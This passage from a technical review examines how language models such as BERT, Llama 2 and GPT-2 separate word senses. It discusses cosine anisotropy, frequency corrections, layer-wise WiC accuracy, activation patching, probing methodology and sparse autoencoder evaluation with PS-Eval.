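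Few people would say that "once" has many more meanings than "winked". Ethayarajh (2019) found a similar pattern in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" have few senses, but the vectors for their different occurrences had some of the lowest average cosine similarities. He concluded that the variation in a word's vectors depends more on the variety of contexts it appears in than on its number of senses.

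Frequency may matter mainly because common words appear in more varied contexts. The regressions can't settle this, since Zhou and colleagues did not retrain BERT with altered word counts. If this explanation is right, the spread isn't a fault in the model. The vector for a common verb may contain a lot of information about its sentence besides the verb's sense, and differences in that information lower cosine similarity even when the sense is the same.

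### Correcting cosine for frequency

Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by ℓ2 Norm Discounting*, proposed a correction that they fitted to WiC. They observed that a word's average vector in BERT's last layer tends to be longer when the word is common. Because cosine divides by the lengths of the vectors, they suggested discounting those lengths:

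cos_α(**x**, **y**) = (**x** · **y**) / (‖**x**‖ α(f_x) ‖**y**‖ α(f_y))

α(f) = 1 + m(b − log f)

Here f is the word's frequency. The parameters m and b were fitted on the WiC training pairs, separately for stop words (very common function words) and all other words. For the other words, m was 0.00427, b was 4.821, and the best cut-off was 0.545.

Suppose a word occurs 100,000 times and two of its uses have a cosine of 0.52. With natural logarithms, α is about 0.971. The formula divides the cosine by α twice, which gives 0.52/0.943 ≈ 0.55, so the pair moves from "different" to "same". For a word that occurs 100 times, α is almost exactly 1, so the cosine barely changes.

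The length explanation is doubtful. Cosine depends only on the angle between vectors, so longer vectors can have lower cosines only if the angles between them are wider, which length doesn't explain. On WiC, where both vectors belong to the same word, the frequency correction is equivalent to keeping cosine unchanged and using a lower cut-off for common words.

The correction roughly halved the slope of cosine against frequency on the training pairs. On the development pairs, the results were:

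| Measure | Ordinary cosine | Discounted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: "same" pairs that the classifier finds | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Precision: "same" answers that are right | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| F1, which combines the two | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues regard this as solving the problem, but they don't report accuracy for the discounted version, which can be worked out roughly from the table. If half the pairs are "same", the classifier with discounting wrongly labels 0.84 × 0.39/0.61 ≈ 54% of the "different" pairs as "same", so its accuracy is (84 + 46)/2 = 65%. The same calculation for ordinary cosine gives 66%, close to the 66.7% they report. Discounting made the classifier label more pairs "same" without making it more accurate. They don't compare discounting with a lower cut-off for all words, which would also have raised recall and reduced precision.

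### Vectors that all point the same way

Cosine has another problem for both rare and common words, because in many models the hidden states of unrelated words point in similar directions. Ethayarajh measured this effect, called anisotropy, as the average cosine between randomly chosen words. It was about 0.6 in GPT-2's middle layers and close to 1 in its last layer.

A raw cosine therefore means little without a baseline. If random words average a cosine of 0.99, two uses of a word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than an average pair of random words, even though 0.95 looks high. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the random average for each layer. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also rescales the result by 1 − μ, where μ is the random average, to make models with different baselines easier to compare.

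Neither correction changes the order of the pairs, so neither can change a correlation on SCWS or the accuracy of a tuned cut-off on WiC. A high baseline is a problem for these benchmarks only if its cause also changes that order.

*All Bark and No Bite* gives a reason to think it does. In this paper, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) broke cosine down by dimension. Dimension i contributes

uᵢvᵢ / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

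to the cosine of **u** and **v**, and the contributions add up to the whole. For random pairs of tokens in BERT's last four layers, which are the ones that Zhou and colleagues averaged, they found:

| Layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest dimension | Variation in cosine still explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.38 | 74% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 82% | 12% |
| 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
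| 12 | 0.37 | 69% | 21% |

One dimension out of 768 accounts for most of the average cosine. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed it and recomputed the cosines, the new values explained only 5% to 22% of the variation in the old ones. In word2vec, no dimension contributed more than about 3% of the average cosine.

These dominant dimensions react strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. WiC's target words are nouns and verbs, so these dimensions may affect its pairs less than they affect random tokens.

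### Standardising the vectors

Corrections that change the vectors themselves can reorder the pairs. Timkey and van Schijndel compared four:

- subtracting the average vector
- standardisation, which subtracts the average and then divides each dimension by its standard deviation
- "all-but-the-top", which subtracts the average and removes the few directions in which the vectors vary most
- replacing each vector's entries by their ranks, so that an extreme entry is merely the largest

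An invented example shows why subtracting the average may not be enough. Suppose the first coordinate is large and irrelevant, and the second gives the sense of "bank". The money uses are (102, 1) and (98, 1), and the river uses are (102, −1) and (98, −1). All the raw cosines are above 0.99. Subtracting the average, (100, 0), gives (2, 1) and (−2, 1) for money and (2, −1) and (−2, −1) for rivers. The two money uses then have a cosine of −0.6, while the money use (2, 1) and the river use (2, −1) have a cosine of 0.6. The irrelevant coordinate still dominates because it varies more. Standardisation divides it by its standard deviation, 2, which makes both cosines 0. The sense coordinate then counts as much as the irrelevant one, and a real model may have many such coordinates.

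Timkey and van Schijndel tested the corrections on four datasets of word similarity without context, including WordSim-353. Standardisation worked best, bringing cosines closer to human ratings in nearly every layer of every model, except BERT's early layers. The last layers had seemed much worse than the middle ones, but after standardisation they did about as well, so they already contained the information about word similarity. But the tests used vectors averaged over hundreds of sentences, so they don't show how much standardisation would help on WiC or SCWS.

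Standardisation also reorders cosines more for some models and sentences than for others. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) reports the Spearman correlation between cosines before and after standardisation. In English, the correlation was 0.96 for both BERT and Llama 2 on natural sentences, so the order hardly changed. On neutral sentences, it was 0.89 for BERT and only 0.65 for Llama 2.

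Other methods account for word frequency or replace cosine. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) weights words by frequency when it computes the average and spread of static embeddings, which improved results on sentence-level tasks. In *Rethinking Word Similarity*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise words from their BERT vectors and treated two words as similar if the classifier tended to confuse them. This measure had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings on WordSim-353, compared with 0.54 for cosine. It would need changes for WiC, because both vectors there belong to the same word.

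### Newer models

Anisotropy is still common. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the average cosine between random hidden states. They also counted how many directions are needed to capture 98% of the variance in one layer of each model.

| Model | Average random cosine | Directions for 98% of variance |
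|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |

OPT and Qwen3 have the same average cosine, but Qwen3's vectors vary almost entirely in two directions, while OPT's vary in thousands. The average doesn't show whether a few directions account for most of the variation. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) makes a related point, that subtracting the mean from all the vectors changes their average cosine but not how evenly they vary across the available dimensions.

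Some models show much less anisotropy than others. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last hidden states of different prompts and found average cosines of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, but 0.8 in Pythia. A cut-off or correction tuned on one model may therefore be useless for another.

Dominant dimensions can also help a model predict the next token, though Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing them from GPT-2 barely changed its predictions. When Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, set 12 such dimensions to zero in the last layer of Llama 3 8B, its next-token accuracy fell from 49.2% to 41.8%. In most of the eight models they studied, these dimensions made common tokens such as "the" more likely to be predicted next. The cosine between two uses of "bank" in the last layer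 may therefore depend partly on whether a common word is likely to follow each one.

Research on the frequency effect itself has advanced less. The regressions on WiC and SCWS and the length correction all used BERT Base. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* that frequent tokens moved less during the later part of training in Pythia and SmolLM2, but they measured the tokens' starting vectors, before the model adds context. It is still unknown whether common words also get lower cosines in the hidden states of recent models.

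### Reading a low threshold score

Anisotropy doesn't by itself predict a low score on WiC. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on last-layer vectors from versions of two Llama models. One probe received only the cosine of the two target-word vectors, so it worked much like a threshold classifier. Versions with additional training on sentence similarity got the best WiC scores. One form of this training also produced the highest average cosine between random WiC target words, yet models trained that way generally did better on the paper's tests than the other Llama versions.

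A low threshold score means that no single cut-off on those cosines separates "same" from "different" pairs well. The vectors may still encode the difference in sense, but differences in frequency, word form or one dominant dimension can outweigh it in the cosine.

Researchers can't assume that a model with a low score still separates senses cleanly. Correcting for frequency left BERT's accuracy on WiC at about 65%, so frequency bias probably isn't the main reason the model scores below the human 80%. A stronger test would standardise the vectors and also train a probe on them. If accuracy rose sharply, the problem would be mostly cosine similarity. If it didn't, the cause could still be the choice of layer, too little training data for the probe or WiC's labels.

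## Where in a language model word senses separate

A WiC score based on a model's vectors depends on the layer they come from. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, for example, has 32 layers and computes a new hidden state for the target word at each one. Testing every layer shows how far up the network a word's senses separate.

The experimenter runs each sentence through the model once and stores the target word's hidden state at every layer. Running a threshold classifier on each layer's vectors gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Each layer needs its own cut-off because typical cosines differ so much between layers. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024; not the Liu team that measured context bias) tested Llama 2 in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* and found that the best cut-off fell from 0.95 at the bottom of the network to 0.25 about a quarter of the way up. Experimenters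 who use probes instead of a threshold train a separate probe for each layer.

The highest point of such a curve slightly overstates how well the best layer performs, because if several neighbouring layers are equally good, sampling error decides which one scores highest. Differences between layers also show only when the model does well enough on the test. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states from two small models, with 70 and 170 million parameters, reached only 56–58% on WiC, and concludes that such models are too weak for the test to be diagnostic.

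### When the deciding words come too late

A left-to-right model gives a word the same vector in two sentences that are identical up to and including that word, as Haber and Poesio found with GPT-2. In "The bank of the river" and "The bank to save money", the words that distinguish the two senses come after "bank", so no threshold classifier or probe can tell the uses apart from the vectors for "bank". The model may still distinguish the senses once it processes "river", but that information is in the vectors for later words.

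Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing which sentences or models to test. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) used only the 504 noun pairs in RAW-C, where the deciding word comes before the noun, as in "marinated lamb". It left out the verbs because their deciding words come after them, as in "broke the promise". In the Spanish counterpart of RAW-C, the deciding word always follows the target, so *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (Trott and Rivière, 2026) tested only models that read in both directions.

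In WiC sentences, the words that reveal the target word's sense can come before or after it. To test a left-to-right model on all of them, an experimenter can write each sentence twice and take the target word's vector from the second copy. In "the bank of the river the bank of the river", the second "bank" comes after the first "river", so its vector can include information from "river".

Another option is to add a prompt. Liu and colleagues used *The bank in this sentence: "the bank of the river" means in one word:* and took the vector of the final colon. At that point the model has processed the whole sentence and is about to predict a one-word paraphrase. The vector may capture the meaning well, but it isn't the model's vector for "bank", and it depends on the prompt's wording.

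The most drastic option is to change the model so that each word can attend to the words after it. The model wasn't trained to do this, so it needs further training, which may change its vectors in many other ways.

### The layers of Llama 2

Researchers had already found surface features of the text in BERT's lower layers, grammar in the middle layers and meaning near the top. In 2019, Ethayarajh found that word vectors in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 became more specific to their contexts in higher layers, but that alone doesn't establish that senses separate there.

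Liu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on WiC, with BERT Large for comparison. They tried both raw and standardised vectors. The best accuracies in per cent, with the layer in brackets, were:

| Vector | Raw | Standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, target word | 60.9 (6) | 62.9 (12) |
| Llama 2, target word in second copy | 64.6 (8) | 68.4 (7) |
| Llama 2, colon after prompt | 68.9 (23) | 69.2 (20) |
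| BERT Large, target word | 67.8 (23) | 71.0 (22) |

Repeating the sentence added 5.5 points to the standardised score, so a good part of Llama 2's apparent weakness came from lacking the rest of the sentence as context. Standardisation improved the score in every row, by between 0.3 and 3.8 points. BERT Large still scored higher, with about a twentieth of the parameters.

For Llama 2's target word, accuracy rises through the lower layers and then falls, whether or not the sentence is repeated. By contrast, Liu and colleagues describe a rising curve for BERT Large, with its best result near the top. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) summarises the Llama 2 result as a peak around layers 6 to 8, but omits the best standardised result for the unrepeated sentence, which came at layer 12.

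Liu and colleagues think that Llama 2's lower layers interpret the current word and its upper layers predict the next one. BERT, by contrast, is trained to restore masked words, so its vector for a position has to keep representing the word at that position. To test their idea about Llama 2, they repeated the sentence and took the vector of the word just before the target in the second copy, such as the "the" before the second "bank". Accuracy from this vector kept rising with depth. In the upper layers, the vector for "the" apparently holds information about the coming "bank", while the vector for "bank" has shifted to representing what follows.

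The result fits their explanation, but the repeated sentence makes "bank" unusually easy to predict. The model can look up what followed "the" in the first copy of the sentence, and may copy information about the sense along with the word. In ordinary text, the vector before an ambiguous word might contain much less information about that word's meaning.

### Different models, different depths

A broader comparison, *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2025), found no single best depth. It tested 21 models on 100 English and 100 Chinese homonyms. The test sentences came from language models rather than WiC, with ten for each of a word's two meanings, and linguists checked them.

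Their score compares uses with the same meaning against uses with different meanings. They first turn each cosine into an angle:

similarity = 90 − arccos(cosine) × 180/π

They then subtract the average similarity of random words from the same sentences, and take the difference between the same-meaning and different-meaning averages. Ignoring the random words, if two river uses of "bank" have a cosine of 0.8 and a river use and a money use have a cosine of 0.5, the similarities are about 53 and 30, and the score is 23. Some of the English results were:

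| Model | Best layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 7 of 12 | 18.5 |
| BERT Large | 15 of 24 | 20.8 |
| RoBERTa Large | 21 of 24 | 13.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3 Large | 12 of 24 | 25.3 |
| GPT-2 | 9 of 12 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 of 48 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | in the lowest third | 16.9 |

The first four models process text in both directions, and their best layers range from the middle to near the top. GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 both process text from left to right and are trained to predict the next word, but their best layers are at opposite ends of the network. So neither reading direction nor next-word training alone can explain the depth of the best layer.

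BERT Large's best layer was 15 on Ma and colleagues' test but 22 on WiC. Their test uses only homonyms, while WiC includes many related senses. They also measure the gap between two average cosines, which can be wide even when the individual cosines overlap a lot, and that overlap makes a threshold classifier less accurate.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports similarly mixed results using another cosine-based score, which is lower when senses separate better. Of the five layers it lists for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, layer 10 of 40 is best, with 0.26, and the score is back up to 0.46 by layer 15. GPT-2 does best in its last layer. ELECTRA, which reads in both directions, does best at layer 6 of 12, with 0.25, and much worse in its last layer, with 0.54. Testing only the last layer would therefore underrate ELECTRA and probably Llama 2, but not GPT-2.

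### Letting Llama read in both directions

Feng and colleagues used only the last layer when they tested whether two-way attention improves Llama's word vectors. They compared Llama 2 7B and Sheared-Llama, a pruned model with 1.3 billion parameters, against modified versions that other researchers had released.

The first modification lets words attend in both directions and trains the model to predict masked words from the text on both sides. Two further versions add contrastive training on whole sentences, one with labelled pairs and one without.

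The clearest evidence on reading direction comes from a task with five-word sentences, each containing a subject, a verb and an object. A probe gets one word's vector and has to classify another word, for example by deciding whether the object is animate. With the first word's vector from ordinary Sheared-Llama, the probe's accuracy on this was 53.9%, close to guessing, because that vector has no information about later words. Two-way attention, which gives it that information, raised accuracy to 85.0%. But accuracy at telling from the last word's vector whether the subject was animate fell from 94.3% to 76.6%. Adding labelled contrastive training raised both scores to 99.3%.

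The other four tasks probe the target word's own vector. One asks whether a verb describes an action with a natural endpoint (telicity) and whether it describes something that lasts (duration). Two more ask the probe to predict human ratings, of how concrete a word is in its sentence and of how strongly it involves each of 11 senses and kinds of bodily action. The last is WiC, here with a probe that receives only the cosine. Accuracies are in per cent, and the ratings rows give Spearman correlations:

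| Task | BERT Base | Llama 2 | Two-way | Two-way, unlabelled contrastive | Two-way, labelled contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telicity | 82.9 | 83.9 | 73.2 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Duration | 91.7 | 90.9 | 86.0 | 93.1 | 93.5 |
| Concreteness | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Sensory and bodily ratings | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| WiC | 61.8 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 60.0 | 61.8 |

Two-way attention alone made Llama 2 worse on every task except WiC, and contrastive training reversed the losses. WiC was also the only task on which ordinary Llama 2 scored clearly below BERT Base. For Sheared-Llama, two-way attention lowered the WiC score from 57.5% to 51.8%, and contrastive training raised it to 62.9% without labels and 65.0% with them.

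Feng and colleagues write that the contrastive versions of Sheared-Llama beat both BERT models on WiC, but BERT Large scored higher in their results, at 67.9%. The test had only 280 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about ±6 points, and few of the WiC comparisons are reliable. The modified Llama 2 models also started from the chat version, while the unmodified one was the base version, so some of the differences may come from chat training.

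The choice of layer matters here too. Liu and colleagues got 60.9% from raw Llama 2 vectors at layer 6, compared with 53.6% from the last layer in this study. The methods and test pairs differ, but much of the sense information was probably in lower layers. If so, contrastive training may have helped mainly by shifting the last layer away from next-word prediction, and vectors from a lower layer might have scored better without extra training.

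### Close vectors with different predictions

If the upper layers mostly compute the next word, two uses of a word could have similar vectors there and still lead to very different predictions. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, looked for this in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. They wrote their own sentences with the help of a language model instead of using WiC. Depending on the model, they kept 156 to 167 pairs for homonyms such as "bank" and 86 to 94 for words that have gained a newer, related meaning, such as "mouse".

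At each layer they measured the cosine distance between the target word's two hidden states. They also applied the model's final step, which turns a vector into next-word probabilities, to the hidden states of earlier layers. This technique is called the logit lens. They compared the two resulting sets of probabilities, P and Q, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

This measure is 0 if the predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. In GPT-2, the average for homonyms rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late ones. The average also rose with depth in the other models. Cosine distance, by contrast, peaked in the middle layers.

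Scott and colleagues then swapped the target word's hidden state at one layer with the one from the other sentence and let the model carry on. This is called activation patching. They counted how many of the ten likeliest next words matched those of the sentence the vector came from. The results for homonyms, with patching in one of the two directions, were:

| Model | Cosine distance: early, middle, late | Matching predictions: early, middle, late |
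|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 79%, 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 28%, 73%, 95% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 23%, 66%, 95% |

They conclude that the late layers still contain and use the difference in sense, although cosine similarity shows less of it. They think this could explain an earlier finding that models' answers about word similarity correlated only weakly with distances between their own vectors.

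The patching result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the last layer, the next-word prediction at a position depends only on the vector at that position, so swapping the vector has to swap the prediction, and a figure near 100% in the late layers follows from how a transformer works. The swap also carries over everything the vector contains about its sentence, not only the word's sense. The results for the middle layers are more informative because they show that a single vector determines most of the prediction well before the last layer.

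Some of the sentences also have the left-to-right problem. One pair that all three models kept is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The text is the same up to "pen", so the cosine distance between the two vectors for "pen" has to be 0 at every layer. The patching example, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", has the same flaw, so swapping the two vectors for "bank" would change nothing. In "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank", so the vector for "bank" cannot reflect it. Any distance between that vector and the one for "bank" in a sentence about depositing money comes from the words before "bank".

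As a control, they compared homonyms in Llama with ordinary words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The middle-layer distance was 0.55 for homonyms and 0.22 for the control words. But the homonym sentences differ in topic and wording as well as sense, while the reordered sentences contain the same words. They did not compare differently worded sentences that use "bank" in the same sense, a comparison that Ma and colleagues' score includes.

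In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing the activations at a single early layer removed nearly all the distance between the two uses in later layers. In Llama, it removed only about 8% of that distance, yet the difference between the predictions almost disappeared. Scott and colleagues could find no feature of the models' design that explains why they responded differently.

### Following attention to the deciding word

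Information about "marinated" can reach "lamb" only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head weights words in its own way. Rivière and Trott used RAW-C to find heads that link an ambiguous noun to the word that determines its meaning.

They used Pythia, a family of left-to-right models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. For each model, they measured the share of variation in human relatedness ratings that its cosine distances explained. This was 15% for the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, 52% for one with 410 million, and 60% for the best, which has 6.9 billion. The smallest model had nearly reached its final score after 1.4% of its training, and at around the same time two heads in its third layer attended more to the deciding word.

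One of these heads gave the deciding word an average of 76% of its attention, but only because that word comes immediately before the noun in RAW-C. When Rivière and Trott inserted words between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended mostly to "of", while the other head still attended to "friendly". When the deciding word was a verb, as in "swung the bat", mostly different heads attended to it, so neither head was a general mechanism for ambiguity. In the 410-million-parameter model, several heads attended to the deciding word in all of these versions.

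Rivière and Trott then switched off the heads by zeroing the weights that control where they attend. In the small model, this reduced explained variance by about 0.03 more than switching off other heads in the same layer, or around a fifth of the total. In the larger model, the extra reduction averaged only 0.001 across layers and disappeared in the best layer. The larger model has 384 heads and the small model has 24, so other heads may perform the same function. It's also unclear whether the switched-off heads handle ambiguity in particular. They might link "marinated" to an unambiguous word like "pork" in the same way, which Rivière and Trott suggest testing in future work.

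Attention patterns are unreliable evidence without such interventions. Trott and Rivière compared 24 models on the English and Spanish datasets. Contrary to their expectation, more attention to the deciding word was associated with worse scores after they accounted for how models split words into tokens and how their vectors were spread. They suggest that good models may distribute disambiguation over many heads, or that the maximum attention in a layer is a poor measure.

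Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, asked more generally which words receive context and which provide it. They tested ten models, from BERT Base to the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, on 800 words in 16 categories. They used their own words and templates, without WiC pairs or sense labels.

They measured how much information a word carries alone by putting it into 150 questions, such as one about the gender of the person named. For each question, they compared the model's answer probabilities for that word with the average over all 800 words, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions. A word's score is its average divergence over the questions. "Newton" scores higher than a common first name because it moves the model's answers further from the average.

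They then put every word into the same 128 sentence templates and computed the cosines between each word's vectors. The vectors of words that carried less information generally varied more from sentence to sentence, even when they kept only grammatical sentences. This resembles the link between frequency and spread in BERT's vectors, since common words also tend to carry less information on this measure. The result shows which words' vectors depend more on context, but not whether that variation separates senses.

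The study also offers a way to describe what a head looks for. Before the head turns its scores into weights, the score that a word with vector **h₁** gives to a word with vector **h₂** is, up to a constant, a sum of products:

λ₁(**q₁**·**h₁**)(**k₁**·**h₂**) + λ₂(**q₂**·**h₁**)(**k₂**·**h₂**) + …

The directions **q** and **k** and the strengths λ come from the head's weights. A term is large and positive when the first word's vector matches a **q** and the second word's vector matches the corresponding **k**. In one head of Llama 3.2 1B, a pair of these directions responds to words for festivals and seasonal events. This head attends from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween", and Cho and colleagues describe it as turning the vegetable into a Halloween pumpkin. When they set that pair's λ to zero, the attention weakened. This is a possible mechanism for modulation, where context shifts a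 word's meaning within a sense. However, they tested only the pair's effect on attention, not whether it moves the vectors for the two kinds of pumpkin apart.

### What a successful probe proves

If a probe on layer 10 beats guessing on WiC, the vectors contain something that helps predict the labels, but the probe may have learned about particular words instead of senses. Word identity alone can predict many labels on other tasks. When Feng and colleagues gave BERT Base the verb without its sentence, the telicity probe still scored 74.8%, compared with 82.9% in context. WiC limits this problem by using the same word in both sentences, but a probe can still learn that a particular word's pairs are usually "different".

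That only helps if the test words also occur in training. Feng and colleagues used 1,120 pairs for training and 280 for testing, a total of 1,400, which is the size of WiC's official test set. That set has 1,184 target words with at most three pairs each, so if they split it at random, about a quarter of the test pairs would have a target word that also appears in training. They don't report the overlap. Putting all the pairs for a word on the same side of the split would prevent it.

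Another check is a control task, in which the experimenter trains the same kind of probe on random labels and compares its accuracy with that on the real ones. Feng and colleagues report that their probes did much better on the real labels in all five tasks. For BERT Base on WiC with cosine, the probe scored 61.8% on real labels and 50.4% on random ones. But when the probe for Sheared-Llama received the absolute difference between the two vectors, it scored 56.8% and 56.1%, a difference of two pairs out of 280.

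Random labels can reveal whether a probe memorises words only if each word keeps the same label throughout. For example, every pair for "bank" might be labelled "same" and every pair for "bed" "different". A probe that then does well on test pairs for words it saw in training has memorised those words. If each pair gets its own random label instead, the training pairs don't help predict the test labels, so even a probe that memorises every training pair should score about 50%.

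Larger probes can memorise more of the training pairs. Each vector in Sheared-Llama has 2,048 numbers, so a probe that takes two vectors and passes them to 20 units has about 82,000 weights in its first layer alone, and these are fitted on 1,120 pairs. If the vector for "bank" records only that "river" is nearby, a large probe can also learn to infer the sense from that, even if the model never does.

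Very simple probes can instead miss information that the vectors contain. When Feng and colleagues gave a linear probe both vectors side by side, its accuracy was between 50.0% and 56.1% for all ten models. This result is weak evidence about the vectors, because a linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can't check whether two sense markers match. A linear probe given the cosine similarity, which already compares the two vectors, reached 66.4% with BERT Large.

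Even a probe that passes every check shows only that a model's hidden states contain the information. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes could decode ambiguity from models' hidden states, although the models did not reliably identify it when asked directly. Information that a probe can find may therefore have little effect on a model's answers.

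Scott and colleagues make the same distinction about their own study, which measured distances and the effects of swapping vectors but trained no probes. Rivière and Trott did intervene, but they measured the effect on cosine distances, so their experiment shows which heads help separate the vectors but not whether the model relies on that separation. A more direct test would change only the part of a vector that a probe uses to identify the sense, and compare the effect on the model's next words with the effect of a random change of the same size.

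## Testing sparse autoencoders with WiC sentence pairs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands. It needs no labels, unlike a probe, which learns from labelled pairs which part of a hidden state marks a word's sense. Interpretability researchers hope that each SAE feature stands for one concept. If so, the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money should activate different features, and WiC pairs offer a way to check this.

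### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns a hidden state **x** into a list of feature activations **f**, and the decoder tries to rebuild **x** from that list:

**f** = σ(W_enc(**x** − **b**_dec) + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **f** + **b**_dec

The matrices W and the vectors **b** are learned, and σ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Each feature has a direction in the model's vector space, stored as a column of W_dec, so the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of directions. In an invented example, an SAE rebuilds the vector for "bank" in a sentence about a loan as 5 times a direction for the word "bank" plus 3 times a direction for finance, with every other feature at 0.

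Training minimises

L = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The squared error rewards accurate rebuilding. The other term penalises activity, which pushes weak features to exactly 0, and λ sets the balance between the two. Training also has to limit the length of the directions, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

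Researchers give an SAE many more features than the hidden state has entries because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions. One neuron may then respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

A polysemantic neuron is different from a polysemous word. A neuron that responds to both Hebrew text and football scores is polysemantic, although no ambiguous word is involved. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about loans and about rivers looks polysemantic, but it may just detect the word.

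*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* tested how much this matters for 407 ambiguous words in nine models. Two uses of the same word in different senses produced more similar neuron activity than two synonyms did. Standard measures flagged some neurons as polysemantic, and about 57% of the input pairs that activated those neurons shared a word form. That share would be lower in ordinary text, because every input in the test contained an ambiguous word.

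### The PS-Eval test

Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild hidden states and how few features they use. Neither measure tests whether a feature has a single meaning. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, proposed PS-Eval, which uses WiC pairs to test this.

The test uses 1,112 WiC pairs, half labelled "same" and half "different", in which the target word is a single token for GPT-2 Small. Each sentence goes into the format "{context}. The {target word} means" and through the model, and a vector from the model then goes through the SAE. Judging by the format, the vector probably comes from the second occurrence of the target word, in which case it can reflect the whole sentence.

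The scoring rule looks only at the most active feature. If it is the same feature in both contexts, the SAE has in effect answered "same", and if not, "different". No cut-off needs tuning. Suppose an SAE produces these invented results on 200 pairs:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | 80 true positives | 60 false positives |
| Different top feature | 20 false negatives | 40 true negatives |

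The main scores are:

- accuracy, the share of all pairs that it gets right: (80 + 40)/200 = 60%
- recall, the share of "same" pairs with matching top features: 80/100 = 80%
- specificity, the share of "different" pairs with different top features: 40/100 = 40%
- precision, the share of matching top features that belong to "same" pairs: 80/140 ≈ 57%
- F1, which combines precision and recall: 2 × 80/(2 × 80 + 60 + 20) ≈ 0.67

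An SAE whose top feature never changed would be useless, with an accuracy of 50%. But its F1 would be 2 × 100/(2 × 100 + 100) = 0.67, the same as that of the SAE in the table, because F1 doesn't count true negatives.

### Larger autoencoders and open ones

By default, Minegishi and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. Its hidden states have 768 numbers, and the SAEs had 32 times as many features, or 24,576. They call this multiple the expansion ratio, and varied it from 8 to 128. The accuracies in per cent were:

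| Expansion ratio | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 60.1 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Layer 6 | 49.8 | 62.0 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 66.9 |

They conclude that accuracy levels off at a ratio of about 64, which suggests an optimal size. In layer 6, though, accuracy was still rising at 128. With 1,112 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ±3 points, so the results support a gain from small to medium-sized SAEs but aren't precise enough to identify an optimal size.

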